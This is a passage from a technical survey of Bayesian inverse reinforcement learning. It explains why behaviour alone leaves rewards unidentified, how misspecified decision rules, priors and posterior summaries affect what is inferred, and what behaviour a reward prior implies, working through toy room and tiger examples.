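2. Some absurd decompositions, which they call degenerate, are hardly more complex than the policy. A few extra instructions turn a program for $\pi$ into a rule that always returns $\pi$, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. A few others turn it into a reward function that pays 1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 for anything else, paired with a greedy rule that maximises immediate reward.
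3. Every decomposition has a mirror image of similar complexity. Its reward function is $-R$, and its rule flips the sign of any reward function before applying $p$.
4. Any decomposition that people would call reasonable is much more complex than the policy.

Writing $K$ for complexity and $c$ for a small constant, steps 1 and 2 give, for every decomposition $(p, R)$ of $\pi$,

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

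No pair can therefore be much simpler than the degenerate ones. By step 3, simplicity can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite. If step 4 holds, the reasonable decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong prove the first three steps, given a suitable programming language, and conjecture the fourth.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue in an appendix that adding running time to the measure doesn't help. It would penalise the greedy explanation, whose rule must run the whole policy once for each possible action to see which one earns the reward, but a rule that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't help either, because zero is very simple. Requiring a simple rule fails too, because greedy maximisation takes a few lines of code. Requiring the rule and reward to be about equally complex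 would exclude these pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another elsewhere.

The length of a program also depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the true decomposition of a particular person is the single character "0" and all others are extremely long. Switching languages changes every length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The proofs therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which applying a rule to a reward function, flipping a sign or wrapping a policy in a rule that ignores its input adds little to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. The argument might not apply to a language that made human psychology short to describe, but choosing such a language would amount to assuming the answer.

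Even a small constant can matter, because ten bits change the prior odds by a factor of about 1,000. If minimising took ten bits more to express than maximising, the prior would strongly favour an agent that likes room A over one that hates it. But this bias would come from the design of the language, and no observation of the agent could show that the design was right.

Step 4 is the weakest and relies on evidence from human psychology. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A decomposition that treats this as a bias must specify how much each product is really worth to the buyer, but the policy contains only what the buyer pays. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the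 Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and found that they differed over which choices were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This is good evidence that human judgements about rationality are complex, but the process that produces the behaviour may be simpler. For example, a table of every move made by a chess program that searches many moves ahead for a win would be astronomically long, and the shortest description of the program's policy is probably the search procedure together with the goal of winning. If so, the true decomposition is about as simple as the degenerate ones. Applying Occam's razor would then no longer lead us to prefer a wrong answer, but it still wouldn't identify the right one, because a rule that searches for wins regardless of the reward function is about as short.

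*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states that the decision rule and reward together, $(p, R)$, contain strictly more information than the policy $\pi$. The paper also claims that anyone who knows the policy and the rule can deduce the reward. This is too strong, because potential shaping and the other ambiguities remain even when the rule is known, but knowing the rule would narrow the set of possible rewards.

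### Where knowledge of the rule could come from

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. If behaviour and simplicity are not enough to reach these judgements, people must share further assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Mindermann and Armstrong call these assumptions normative. Even the weak assumption that agents seldom seek out what they hate is enough to make the perverse agent in the three-room example improbable. However, behaviour can't confirm such assumptions, and not everyone shares them. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

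Another approach is to learn the rule from tasks whose goals are known. Suppose the observer offers the agent a large payment for reaching room B, and it now goes there. The fixed program would have gone to room A again, and the perverse agent would have avoided the money, so the observer can rule out both. This inference assumes that the agent wants the payment and uses the same rule when nobody is paying. The method therefore still needs a normative assumption, although "people like money" is easier to accept than a full theory of human rationality.

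*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah et al., 2019) pioneered learning decision rules from data. One version starts with a flexible model of a noisily rational agent and adapts it to the mistakes in the demonstrations, so it assumes that the true rule is not too far from noisy rationality. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge.

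Identifying the agent's decision rule correctly can be worth the effort. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares an observer who knows a simulated agent's bias with one who always assumes Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption harmed the inference far more than any differences between the biases did. In one example, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead goes to a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one.

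It may also be possible to look inside the agent. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two tens, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are opposites, yet they lead to the same action. Anyone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell which she has. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while if she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

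Anyone inspecting the agent's procedure must know what its parts represent. A variable named "chance of winning" could hold anything, and the variables in a brain have no names. In the three-room example, inspection would quickly identify the fixed program, because it never compares the rooms. The perverse agent is harder to identify. The optimiser stores a 1 for room A and looks for the largest number, while the perverse agent stores a −1 and looks for the smallest. This second agent is perverse only if its numbers represent rewards, since choosing the smallest number is sensible if they represent penalties.

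### Reward scale and noise

Even an observer who is sure that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule may not know $\beta$. If every reward is $k$ times as large, so is every optimal Q-value, and dividing $\beta$ by $k$ cancels the change:

$$\frac{\beta}{k}\, Q^*_{kR}(s,a) = \beta\, Q^*_{R}(s,a)$$

Behaviour therefore reveals only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards. If the agent takes door A three times out of four, then $\beta\,(r_A - r_B) = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. The reward gap between the rooms is 1.10 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.11 if $\beta = 10$. A careful agent with a mild preference can therefore behave exactly like a careless one with a strong preference, and will do so in every environment if each agent's $\beta$ stays the same.

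The confusion does little harm if the observer only wants to know which policies are better for this agent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an observer who assumes the wrong $\beta$, or the wrong weight $\alpha$ for a soft-optimal agent, still ranks all policies correctly. The scale matters when the observer compares agents, such as when deciding which of two people would benefit more from the last place in room A.

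A prior can partly separate $\beta$ from the reward gap. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gap is at most 2, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.55. A choice with a known reward can also set the scale. Both approaches need $\beta$ to be positive, because a $\beta$ of −1 and a gap of −1.10 fit the data equally well and describe a noisy version of the perverse agent.

### Slightly wrong decision rules

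Any rule simple enough to write down will be wrong in some respects. Suppose the observer assumes a rule $f$, while the agent really follows $g$ and has the reward function $R^*$. With unlimited data, the observer arrives at some $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe two standards for calling $R_h$ usable. It may have the same optimal policies as $R^*$, which is enough for someone able to compute an optimal policy. A stricter standard is that it ranks all policies as $R^*$ does, which matters in complex environments where finding the optimum is impractical. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out which true rules meet each standard:

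| Rule the observer assumes | True rules that preserve the optimal policies | True rules that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann with another $\beta$ |
| Soft-optimal | Some, but with no simple description | Soft-optimal with another $\alpha$ |
| Optimal | None | None |

Assuming Boltzmann choice can thus still work when the observer is quite wrong about how the agent makes mistakes, as long as the agent's most frequent action in each state is the best one. The short-sighted agent does not meet this condition because it makes the same mistake every time.

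None of the three rules guarantees a usable reward function if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transitions, even if the error is small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures the resulting error in the reward with a distance that ignores shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

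To see why, suppose moves in the three-room example can carry rewards. One agent gets 1 for going Left and nothing for anything else. Another gets 1 for going Left and 900 for going Right into the hallway, but loses 1,000 on passing through either door. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later loss is worth −900 at the start, which cancels the 900, so both agents prefer Left by the same margin. With $\gamma = 0.89$, the loss is worth only −890, so going Right is worth 10 to the second agent and beats going Left. If both agents use 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89, the observer can't distinguish them, even though at 0.89 Left is better under the first reward function and Right is better under the second.

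Overturning a preference of 1 in this way takes a later loss of more than 100. Without such large, offsetting rewards, the error can be much smaller. Suppose that only the final rooms carry reward and that a Boltzmann agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ goes Left half the time, because L is worth 0.9 and A, the better of the other two rooms, is worth 1. An observer who assumes no discounting concludes, nearly correctly, that L and A are equally good. The theorem concerns the worst case, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* acknowledges that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the failures. How worried the observer should be depends on how much probability the prior gives to reward functions that cause large errors.

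Errors about transitions can be equally harmful. The same paper describes an agent on a slippery grid, where pressing "right" moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for any of these moves. Another might give 2 for each diagonal move and −1 for the straight one, which also averages 1. On a grid that isn't slippery, pressing "right" always moves the agent straight right, so the agent gets 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. An observer who overlooks the slipperiness may infer the opposite of what the agent wants.

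Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that prefers room A to room B by 0.01 takes door A 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. The distance between their reward functions is still as large as possible, because it does not depend on the size of the preference.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They too find a bad worst case. If actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations they can construct a human decision rule that is very close to the assumed one but leads to a large error in the inferred reward. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice. They then assume that the probability of each action responds smoothly to the reward parameters $\theta$, in a sense called strong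 log-concavity. Informally, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_{\text{inferred}} - \theta_{\text{true}}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between the true and assumed policies in the states the person visits, and $c$ now measures the strength of the log-concavity. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter bound on the error. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including one with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

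The bound assumes that the data identify a single reward function, which excludes the ambiguities behind the discount and transition results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* also objects to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite order. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. Their result is most useful when outside knowledge has already reduced the reward to a few well-chosen parameters.

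### Mistaken beliefs

An agent may choose badly because it is wrong about the world. If it takes door A, it may want what is in room A, or it may want what is in room B and have the doors mixed up. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate wants and beliefs together. They assume a soft-optimal agent that plans with its own model $\hat P$ of the transitions. With $\theta_1$ for the reward parameters and $\theta_2$ for the beliefs, the posterior is

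$$P(\theta_1,\theta_2 \mid D) \;\propto\; \prod_{(s,a,s') \in D} \hat\pi(a \mid s;\theta_1,\theta_2)\; \hat P_{\theta_2}(s' \mid s,a)^{\lambda}$$

The factor $\hat\pi$ measures how well the wants and beliefs together explain the agent's actions. The other factor is the prior, which favours beliefs that would have predicted what actually happened. The number $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the observer expects the agent's model to be. (Since this prior uses the observed transitions, the observer can't write it down in full before seeing any data.)

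Suppose one possible agent wants room A and thinks each door leads to the room with the same letter with probability 0.9. Another wants room B just as much and thinks each door leads to the other room with probability 0.9. Both would take door A equally often, so we can't tell them apart by their actions. After three trips through door A into room A, the prior odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the well-informed agent if $\lambda = 1$, about 2 to 1 if $\lambda = 0.1$, and even if $\lambda = 0$.

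The method therefore separates beliefs from wants by assuming that the agent is well informed. If the agent has mixed up the doors, a large $\lambda$ leads the observer to conclude that it likes room A. Wei and colleagues say that their prior reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent". They report that their algorithms outperform leading methods on simulated robots, but this tests the learned policy's performance, and a policy can perform well even if the inferred beliefs differ from the expert's.

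Observed transitions also provide no test of the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. If the agent has never tried door B, it may prefer room A, or it may prefer room B and think that door B is locked. The observer cannot determine which by choosing a value of $\lambda$, but could find out more by opening door B in front of the agent and watching where it goes.

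## What the data leave to the prior

When nobody can run such an experiment, Bayesian inference still gives a probability to every claim about the agent's rewards. Some of these probabilities reflect the agent's behaviour, but others come only from the prior and would stay the same however long the observer watched.

### Why part of the posterior never moves

Split the reward function into two parts. Let $\phi$ be the part that affects the observed behaviour and $\psi$ the rest. For a soft-optimal agent, $\phi$ is the policy, and $\psi$ is the set of state values $v$ that picks out one member of the feasible set. Once $\phi$ is given, the data $D$ are equally probable whatever $\psi$ is, so $P(D \mid \phi, \psi) = P(D \mid \phi)$. Bayes' theorem then gives

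$$P(\psi \mid \phi, D) = \frac{P(D \mid \phi, \psi)\, P(\psi \mid \phi)}{P(D \mid \phi)} = P(\psi \mid \phi)$$

and the data have dropped out. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove the lemma that makes this apply to IRL. The observed states and actions affect the posterior over rewards only through the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions. Two reward functions that produce the same policy therefore keep their prior odds forever.

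The observer's opinion of $\psi$ can still change indirectly:

$$P(\psi \mid D) = \int P(\psi \mid \phi)\, P(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

If the prior links $\phi$ and $\psi$, learning about $\phi$ shifts the posterior of $\psi$, but that link cannot be tested with the data. With unlimited data, the observer knows the true value $\phi_0$, and the posterior of $\psi$ settles at $P(\psi \mid \phi_0)$. If the prior treats $\phi$ and $\psi$ as independent, the posterior of $\psi$ always equals its prior.

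The result holds for any statistical model with this structure. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, writes that a Bayesian analysis of such a model is always possible with a proper prior, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. Improper priors are riskier, since the posterior may be improper too. Ramachandran and Amir's flat prior over all real numbers has this problem in the three-room example, where the distribution over the rewards' shared constant stays flat, with an infinite total.

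### A room nobody has seen

If a perfect optimiser in the three-room example goes Right and enters room A, the observer learns that A is at least as good as L and B. This leaves one third of the cube of possible rewards. Within that third, $r_A$ has a mean of 0.5, because the largest of three independent uniform draws lies on average three quarters of the way up the range. The other two rewards are spread evenly between −1 and $r_A$, so each has a mean of −0.25.

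Room A's posterior mean of 0.5 comes from the prior. Before the agent moved, the observer already expected the best room, whichever it was, to be worth 0.5. The agent's behaviour showed that room A is the best, but not how good it is. If the prior had run from −10 to 10, the same behaviour would have given room A a posterior mean of 5.

If room A is now closed, then under the posterior the agent is equally likely to prefer L or B. Its first choice, to go Right, is no evidence for B, because A alone accounts for it. A prior that links neighbouring rooms, as the Ising prior does, would change this. Under a Gaussian prior with a correlation of 0.5 between the rewards of A and B, and none with L, an agent seen entering A is 63% likely to prefer B to L.

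Finally, reopen A and add a room D that the agent has never been able to enter. Whether it will now choose D over A depends on the observer's prior for $r_D$:

| Prior for room D | Probability that the agent prefers D to A |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 1/8 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 1/4 |
| Uniform from −1 to 3 | 5/8 |

In the second row, all four rewards come from the same distribution, so D is the best of the four with probability 1/4. In the third row, the chance that $r_D$ exceeds $r_A$ is $(3 - r_A)/4$, which averages 5/8 because $r_A$ averages 0.5. All three priors gave probability 1/3 to what the agent did, so they fit the observation equally well, and they would still do so after a thousand more visits to A. Even the answer of 1/4, which may seem the most neutral, assumes that a room nobody has opened is like the rooms the agent has already chosen from.

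### Contraction and identification

As data come in, the posterior usually becomes narrower than the prior, which statisticians call contraction. The Alignment Auditor, a Bayesian method for inferring the objectives of language models, uses contraction to measure how much the observer has learned, but a posterior can contract a great deal without identifying the reward.

The earlier soft-optimal agent's best room, L, is worth 1.39 more than its worst, B. Unlimited data determine this gap but not the overall level of the rewards. Under the uniform prior from −1 to 1, $r_B$ must lie between −1 and −0.39, because a higher value would put $r_L$ above 1. This reduces the standard deviation of $r_B$ by 69%. If the prior runs from −10 to 10, the same behaviour reduces it by only 7%. Most of the reduction in the first case came from the limits of the prior.

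Averages can also hide what the observer hasn't learned. Suppose a model has 100 reward parameters, and the data reduce the uncertainty about 95 of them by 90% but don't reduce it for the other five. The average reduction is about 86%. If the agent's behaviour in a new environment depends only on those five parameters, the observer can predict it no better than before.

Approximations make matters worse when they treat the parameters as independent. Suppose $r_A$ and $r_B$ have independent Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 1, and the data measure their difference with a standard error of 0.1. In the exact posterior, each reward still has a standard deviation of 0.71, because the two can rise and fall together. The standard variational approximation uses the independent distribution closest to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For Gaussians, this gives each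 reward the standard deviation it would have if the other were known. Here that is 0.10, so each reward looks about seven times as certain as it is. Reporting only the correct standard deviations also loses information, because a reader cannot tell from two values of 0.71 that the difference is known to within about 0.1.

### The mean and the mode

A posterior over reward functions is hard to work with, so people often summarise it by a single reward function, and the choice of summary matters. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues more generally that such single estimates can mislead.

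The mean, the obvious choice, may be a reward function that nobody considered possible. Suppose the observer knows that room L is worth 0.5 and thinks it equally likely that A is worth 1 and B −1, or the reverse. The agent knows which is true. The observer sees it go Right but loses sight of it in the hallway. Both candidate reward functions make Right the best move, but their mean gives A and B a reward of 0 each, so an agent that maximised the mean would go Left.

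The mean reward function can contradict the observed behaviour when the agent's choice in some state is unknown, as here, or when the record is short. It cannot do so if the observer knows the whole policy, because averaging members of any of the feasible sets described earlier gives another member. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Choi and Kim with showing that such contradictions are possible, and explain that the mean is taken over the entire space of reward functions, which may include infinitely many that would have led the agent to act differently.

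Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the mode, the most probable reward function. They show that most earlier IRL algorithms fit into this framework. However, under a uniform prior and optimal choice, every feasible reward function is equally probable, so the mode isn't unique. Even a function that gives every room the same reward can be a mode.

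The mode also depends on how the programmer writes down the reward. To keep a reward between 0 and 1, programmers often compute it from an unrestricted number $x$ with the sigmoid function, $r = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose $x$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The most probable $x$ is 0, which gives a reward of 0.5. Yet the density of $r$, which describes the same beliefs, peaks near 0.0001 and 0.9999 and is lowest between those peaks at 0.5. This happens because the sigmoid squeezes large values of $x$ into a narrow range near 1 and very negative values into a narrow range near 0.

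An observer who wants to predict the agent can avoid both problems by making a prediction from each reward function and averaging the predictions. In the example with the hidden prize, this correctly predicts Right. The mean reward is useful for a different task, choosing a room for the agent without knowing where the prize is. An assistant in that position should choose L, which gives 0.5 for certain rather than 0 on average. The agent should act differently because it knows where the prize is.

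### Listening for the tiger

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, study what an imitator should do when an expert knows something that it doesn't. Their first experiment adapts a classic puzzle. A player faces two doors, one with gold behind it (a reward of 10) and the other with a tiger (−100). Before opening a door, the player can listen, which gives a reward of −1 and a hint about where the tiger is that is right 85% of the time. The expert already knows where the tiger is, so it goes to the gold without listening. An imitator that mistook the expert's choices for random ones and copied them would open a random door and get −45 on average.

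Their method has three steps:

1. They infer rewards from the demonstrations by Bayesian IRL, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero.
2. They rescale the rewards to run from −100 to 10, then set the reward for hearing a hint to $10k$, where $k$ has a separate prior.
3. They compute the best policy for a player who doesn't know where the tiger is.

The experimenters choose the prior for $k$ by hand, and the demonstrations never update it. The prior affects the final policy only through its mean, $k^*$, so a wide prior and a narrow one with the same mean lead to the same behaviour.

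Vuorio and colleagues tried uniform priors over different intervals, with ten training runs for each. As $k^*$ rose towards 1, the agent listened more before opening a door and found the gold more often. But at $k^* = 1$, where a hint is worth as much as the best outcome the expert ever reached, the agent kept listening and never went for the gold.

One can work out by hand how much depends on this choice. With the game's own rewards for the gold and the tiger, and no discounting, the best plans are:

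| Cost of a hint | Value of $k$ | Best plan | Chance of finding the gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | Listen until one door leads by three hints | 99.5% |
| 10 | −1 | Listen once, then open a door | 85% |
| 40 | −4 | Open a door immediately | 50% |

The expert's behaviour is compatible with all three rows, but it sets an upper limit on the reward for a hint. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, and no reward after the gold, an expert who got more than 0.1 per hint would have stopped to listen. The behaviour sets no lower limit, because someone who knows where the gold is has no use for hints, whether the reward for each is −1 or −40. Under the same assumptions, $k^* = 1$ is far above the upper limit. The method can't detect this conflict, because it sets the reward for hints after the inference.

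The tiger's −100 is also an assumption. The demonstrations show only that the expert prefers the gold. If the tiger were worth 9, opening a random door would earn 9.5 on average, and a hint that reduced the reward by 1 could never be worthwhile. Vuorio and colleagues call their limits on the rewards arbitrary, but say the limits reflect how undesirable it is to fail at the task.

They obtained similar results in a larger maze. A policy trained on the inferred rewards alone started by choosing a door at random. With $k^*$ in a middle range, the agent explored about as much as one trained on a hand-built true reward, while other values made it explore too much or too little. They found the middle range by scoring the policies with the true reward, which someone with only demonstrations would not have. They acknowledge that the problem cannot be solved without prior information about the penalty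 for exploring, and leave practitioners to design priors for particular problems.

### How one study justifies its priors

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer what several interacting agents want for themselves and how much they care about each other. Each agent's total reward is its own intrinsic reward plus $\lambda$ times the average intrinsic reward of the others. An agent with $\lambda = 0$ is selfish, one with $\lambda = 1$ gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and one with a negative $\lambda$ wants them to do badly.

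They prove that if each agent acts in two sufficiently different groups, unlimited data identify the agents' altruism levels $\lambda$ exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant. In a simulated kitchen with three chefs who work in pairs, they compare 1,000 demonstrations from one pair with the same number divided among all three pairs. Using all three pairs cuts the error in the intrinsic rewards from 0.225 to 0.016, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The data can also make up for a poor prior on a quantity they identify. The prior gave only 2.5% probability to altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, where the chefs' true levels lay, yet the error in $\lambda$ was just 0.008.

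The data can't help in this way with states the agents never visit. Villin and Dimitrakakis give a reason for each of their priors, and each prior also implies something about those states.

They centre the intrinsic rewards on zero because, they argue, states with little information carry no inherent reward. They consider this safer than assuming incentives in states nobody can reach. But zero is not a neutral value when the constant is undetermined, because an unvisited state worth zero is attractive to an agent whose familiar states are worth less. The settings in their appendix also don't match their stated reason. The Gaussian prior there is on a number that a sigmoid converts to a reward between 0 and 1, so its centre corresponds to a reward of 0.5. With the standard deviation of 1/6 used for their main method, 95% of the prior lies between 0.42 and 0.58. Every true reward in their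 randomly generated test games is 0 or 1. With these settings, an unvisited state has a higher expected reward than a visited one that the observer knows is worth 0.

Their main method first infers the agents' policies and then looks for rewards that would make those policies nearly optimal. The prior over policies favours choosing all actions equally often, because they assume that agents have no clear preference unless there is evidence of one. In an unvisited state of the kitchen, the inferred policy therefore gives each of the five actions a probability close to 20%. The second step looks for rewards that explain this policy, and its measure of fit counts visited and unvisited states alike. Reward functions that make a chef indifferent in unvisited states thus gain some probability, although the observer has no evidence of that indifference. How much they gain depends on $\beta$, because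 a careless agent acts almost at random whatever it wants.

The prior on $\beta$ is exponential, and the stated justification is that behaviour is mostly confident but occasionally inconsistent. That is hard to reconcile with an exponential prior, which favours small values of $\beta$ and so more random behaviour. At the prior mean of 0.1, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1 picks the better one only 52% of the time. The same prior applies in every state, which implies that agents are as reliable in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones.

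The prior for $\lambda$ is uniform between −5 and 5, to allow for the whole range of altruism. Before any data, this gives a 50% chance that a chef would oppose whatever a colleague wanted, and an 80% chance that the chef would give the colleague's welfare more weight, positive or negative, than the chef's own. Data from several groups can correct these figures. Applying the corrected $\lambda$ to a new situation relies on the model's assumption that an agent's altruism is the same whoever it is with.

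Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested how the strength of the reward prior affects their results. With a very tight or very loose Gaussian prior, both their methods struggled to recover altruism and intrinsic rewards, and with a nearly uniform prior, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. Part of the reason may be computational, since they note that a Gaussian prior helps their sampling algorithm converge quickly. In the main experiments, the prior's standard deviation is 1/6 for the method that infers policies first and 1/40 for the one that infers rewards directly. A belief about what the agents want would not depend on the observer's algorithm, so at least one of these values must have another justification.

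## The distribution over behaviour that a reward prior implies

A prior over rewards also makes predictions about behaviour. Draw a reward function from the prior, work out what the agent would do if it had those rewards, and repeat many times. The policies that come out, with their frequencies, form the implied behaviour distribution. (Mathematicians call it the push-forward of the prior.) For a perfect optimiser, the probability of a policy is the prior mass of the reward functions that make it optimal:

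$$P(\pi) = \int \mathbf{1}\big[\pi \text{ is optimal for } R\big]\, P(R)\, dR$$

Under Boltzmann or soft-optimal choice, nearly every reward function gives a slightly different policy, so any single policy has probability zero. It is easier to work with the average probability of an action, $\int \pi_R(a \mid s)\, P(R)\, dR$, where $\pi_R$ is the policy that the choice rule derives from $R$.

The reward prior alone doesn't determine the distribution over behaviour. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) make this explicit in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* by building a joint prior in two stages. They first draw a reward function from a distribution that may depend on the environment, then draw a policy from a distribution that depends on both that function and the environment. Summing the joint prior over all reward functions gives the implied distribution over behaviour, which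 changes if the environment or the decision rule changes.

### Where the agent goes first

In the three-room example, the rewards of rooms L, A and B are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so each room is best with probability 1/3. A perfect optimiser goes Right if the best room is A or B. Before seeing it move, the observer should therefore expect it to go Right with probability 2/3.

The four deterministic policies have these probabilities:

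| Policy | Rewards that make it optimal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left, and door A if in the hallway | $r_L \ge r_A \ge r_B$ | 1/6 |
| Left, and door B if in the hallway | $r_L \ge r_B \ge r_A$ | 1/6 |
| Right, then door A | $r_A$ is the largest | 1/3 |
| Right, then door B | $r_B$ is the largest | 1/3 |

If the hallway leads to $K$ rooms instead of two, each of the $K+1$ rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes Right with probability $K/(K+1)$, or 90% when $K = 9$. Any continuous distribution gives the same answer as the uniform one, as long as the rewards are independent draws from it. Some arguments that advanced AI would seek power start from calculations of this kind.

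Other decision rules can give other answers for the same prior and the same three rooms:

| Decision rule | Average probability of going Right |
|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | 2/3 |
| Always seek the lowest total reward | 2/3 |
| Soft-optimal choice, with any $\alpha$ | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ | 57% |
| Compare only the rewards one step ahead | 1/2 |

The short-sighted agent in the last row compares room L with the hallway, which is worth zero, so it goes Right whenever $r_L$ is negative. The Boltzmann agent looks ahead, but with $\beta = 1$ it makes many mistakes. Even with unlimited rooms behind the hallway, it would go Right only 72% of the time, because the best room is worth at most 1.

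The first and third rows agree only on average. A perfect optimiser always goes Right under two thirds of the reward functions and never under the rest, whereas a soft-optimal agent with a very large $\alpha$ goes Right about two thirds of the time under all of them. An observer who watched a single agent make ten choices could easily tell which kind it was.

Besides the number of rooms, less obvious features of the environment also affect how often the perfect optimiser goes Right. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it goes Right with probability $1/2 + \gamma/6$, which is 65% for $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\gamma = 1$ and the hallway also has a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability is 64%.

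In a game, the decision rule has to cover every player. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) uses Gaussian priors on rewards, partly because they keep the calculations tractable, and assumes that the players follow the unique minimax solution, in which each guards against the other's best reply. The likelihood of a pair of policies is then 1 or 0, as for a perfect optimiser. Suppose each player makes one of two moves, and the four payoffs are independent draws from one Gaussian. Each of the four pairs of moves is the solution with probability 1/6, and in the remaining third of cases both players have to randomise. The prior therefore implies a prediction about how often players will randomise, even if it was chosen for convenience.

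### Uniform rewards favour some policies

Some researchers see the unequal probabilities as a fault. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study a learner who has watched an expert in one environment and must act in another, perhaps under new constraints. The expert's true reward function could be any member of the feasible set, so they look for the policy with the smallest average loss over that set. They argue that picking one member arbitrarily is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst one can be too cautious.

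Averaging over reward functions requires a prior to weight them. Lazzati and Metelli want a prior for someone with no information about the expert, which they take to mean that every deterministic policy should be equally likely. Their Proposition 3.1 shows that the obvious choice, Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior, doesn't meet this standard when applied to every state-action pair, which makes it uniform over a hypercube with $S \times A$ dimensions.

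The proof uses an environment with two states. In the first, the agent can stay or move to the second; in the second, it has two actions that both keep it there. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, only the reward the agent ends up collecting forever matters, so this is the three-room example again, with staying in the role of room L. Staying, combined with a given action in the second state, is optimal for 1/6 of the hypercube, whereas equal treatment of the four policies would require 1/4. This inequality arises because the agent plans ahead. With $\gamma = 0$, it would care only about immediate rewards, and each policy would get 1/4.

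Proposition 3.2 extends the result to Boltzmann and soft-optimal agents, using a single state with two actions. The reward functions that produce a given policy form a line across the square of possible rewards, whose length depends on the policy. If we measure length by the range of one of the two rewards, the line for choosing each action half the time has length 2, and the line for choosing one of them a third of the time has length $2 - \log 2 \approx 1.31$. Some policies have no line, because if rewards differ by at most 2 and $\beta = 1$, the agent can't choose either action more than 88% of the time.

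If rewards depend only on the state, the differences can be more extreme. If the cat that can stay where it is or use the flap optimises perfectly and cares only about where it is, it will go to the better of the two places and stay there. It would go back and forth forever only if the kitchen and the garden had exactly the same reward, which has probability zero under the uniform prior. Lazzati and Metelli use this environment to show that state-only rewards don't remove the inequality. One could also read the example as a reason to doubt their standard. An observer who is sure that only location matters has good reason to think the cat is unlikely to go back and forth forever, and no continuous prior over state-only rewards can make that as likely as staying in the better place.

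### Bounding values instead of rewards

Lazzati and Metelli replace the hypercube with a set of another shape and put a uniform prior on that. Recall that every reward function that makes a policy optimal has the form

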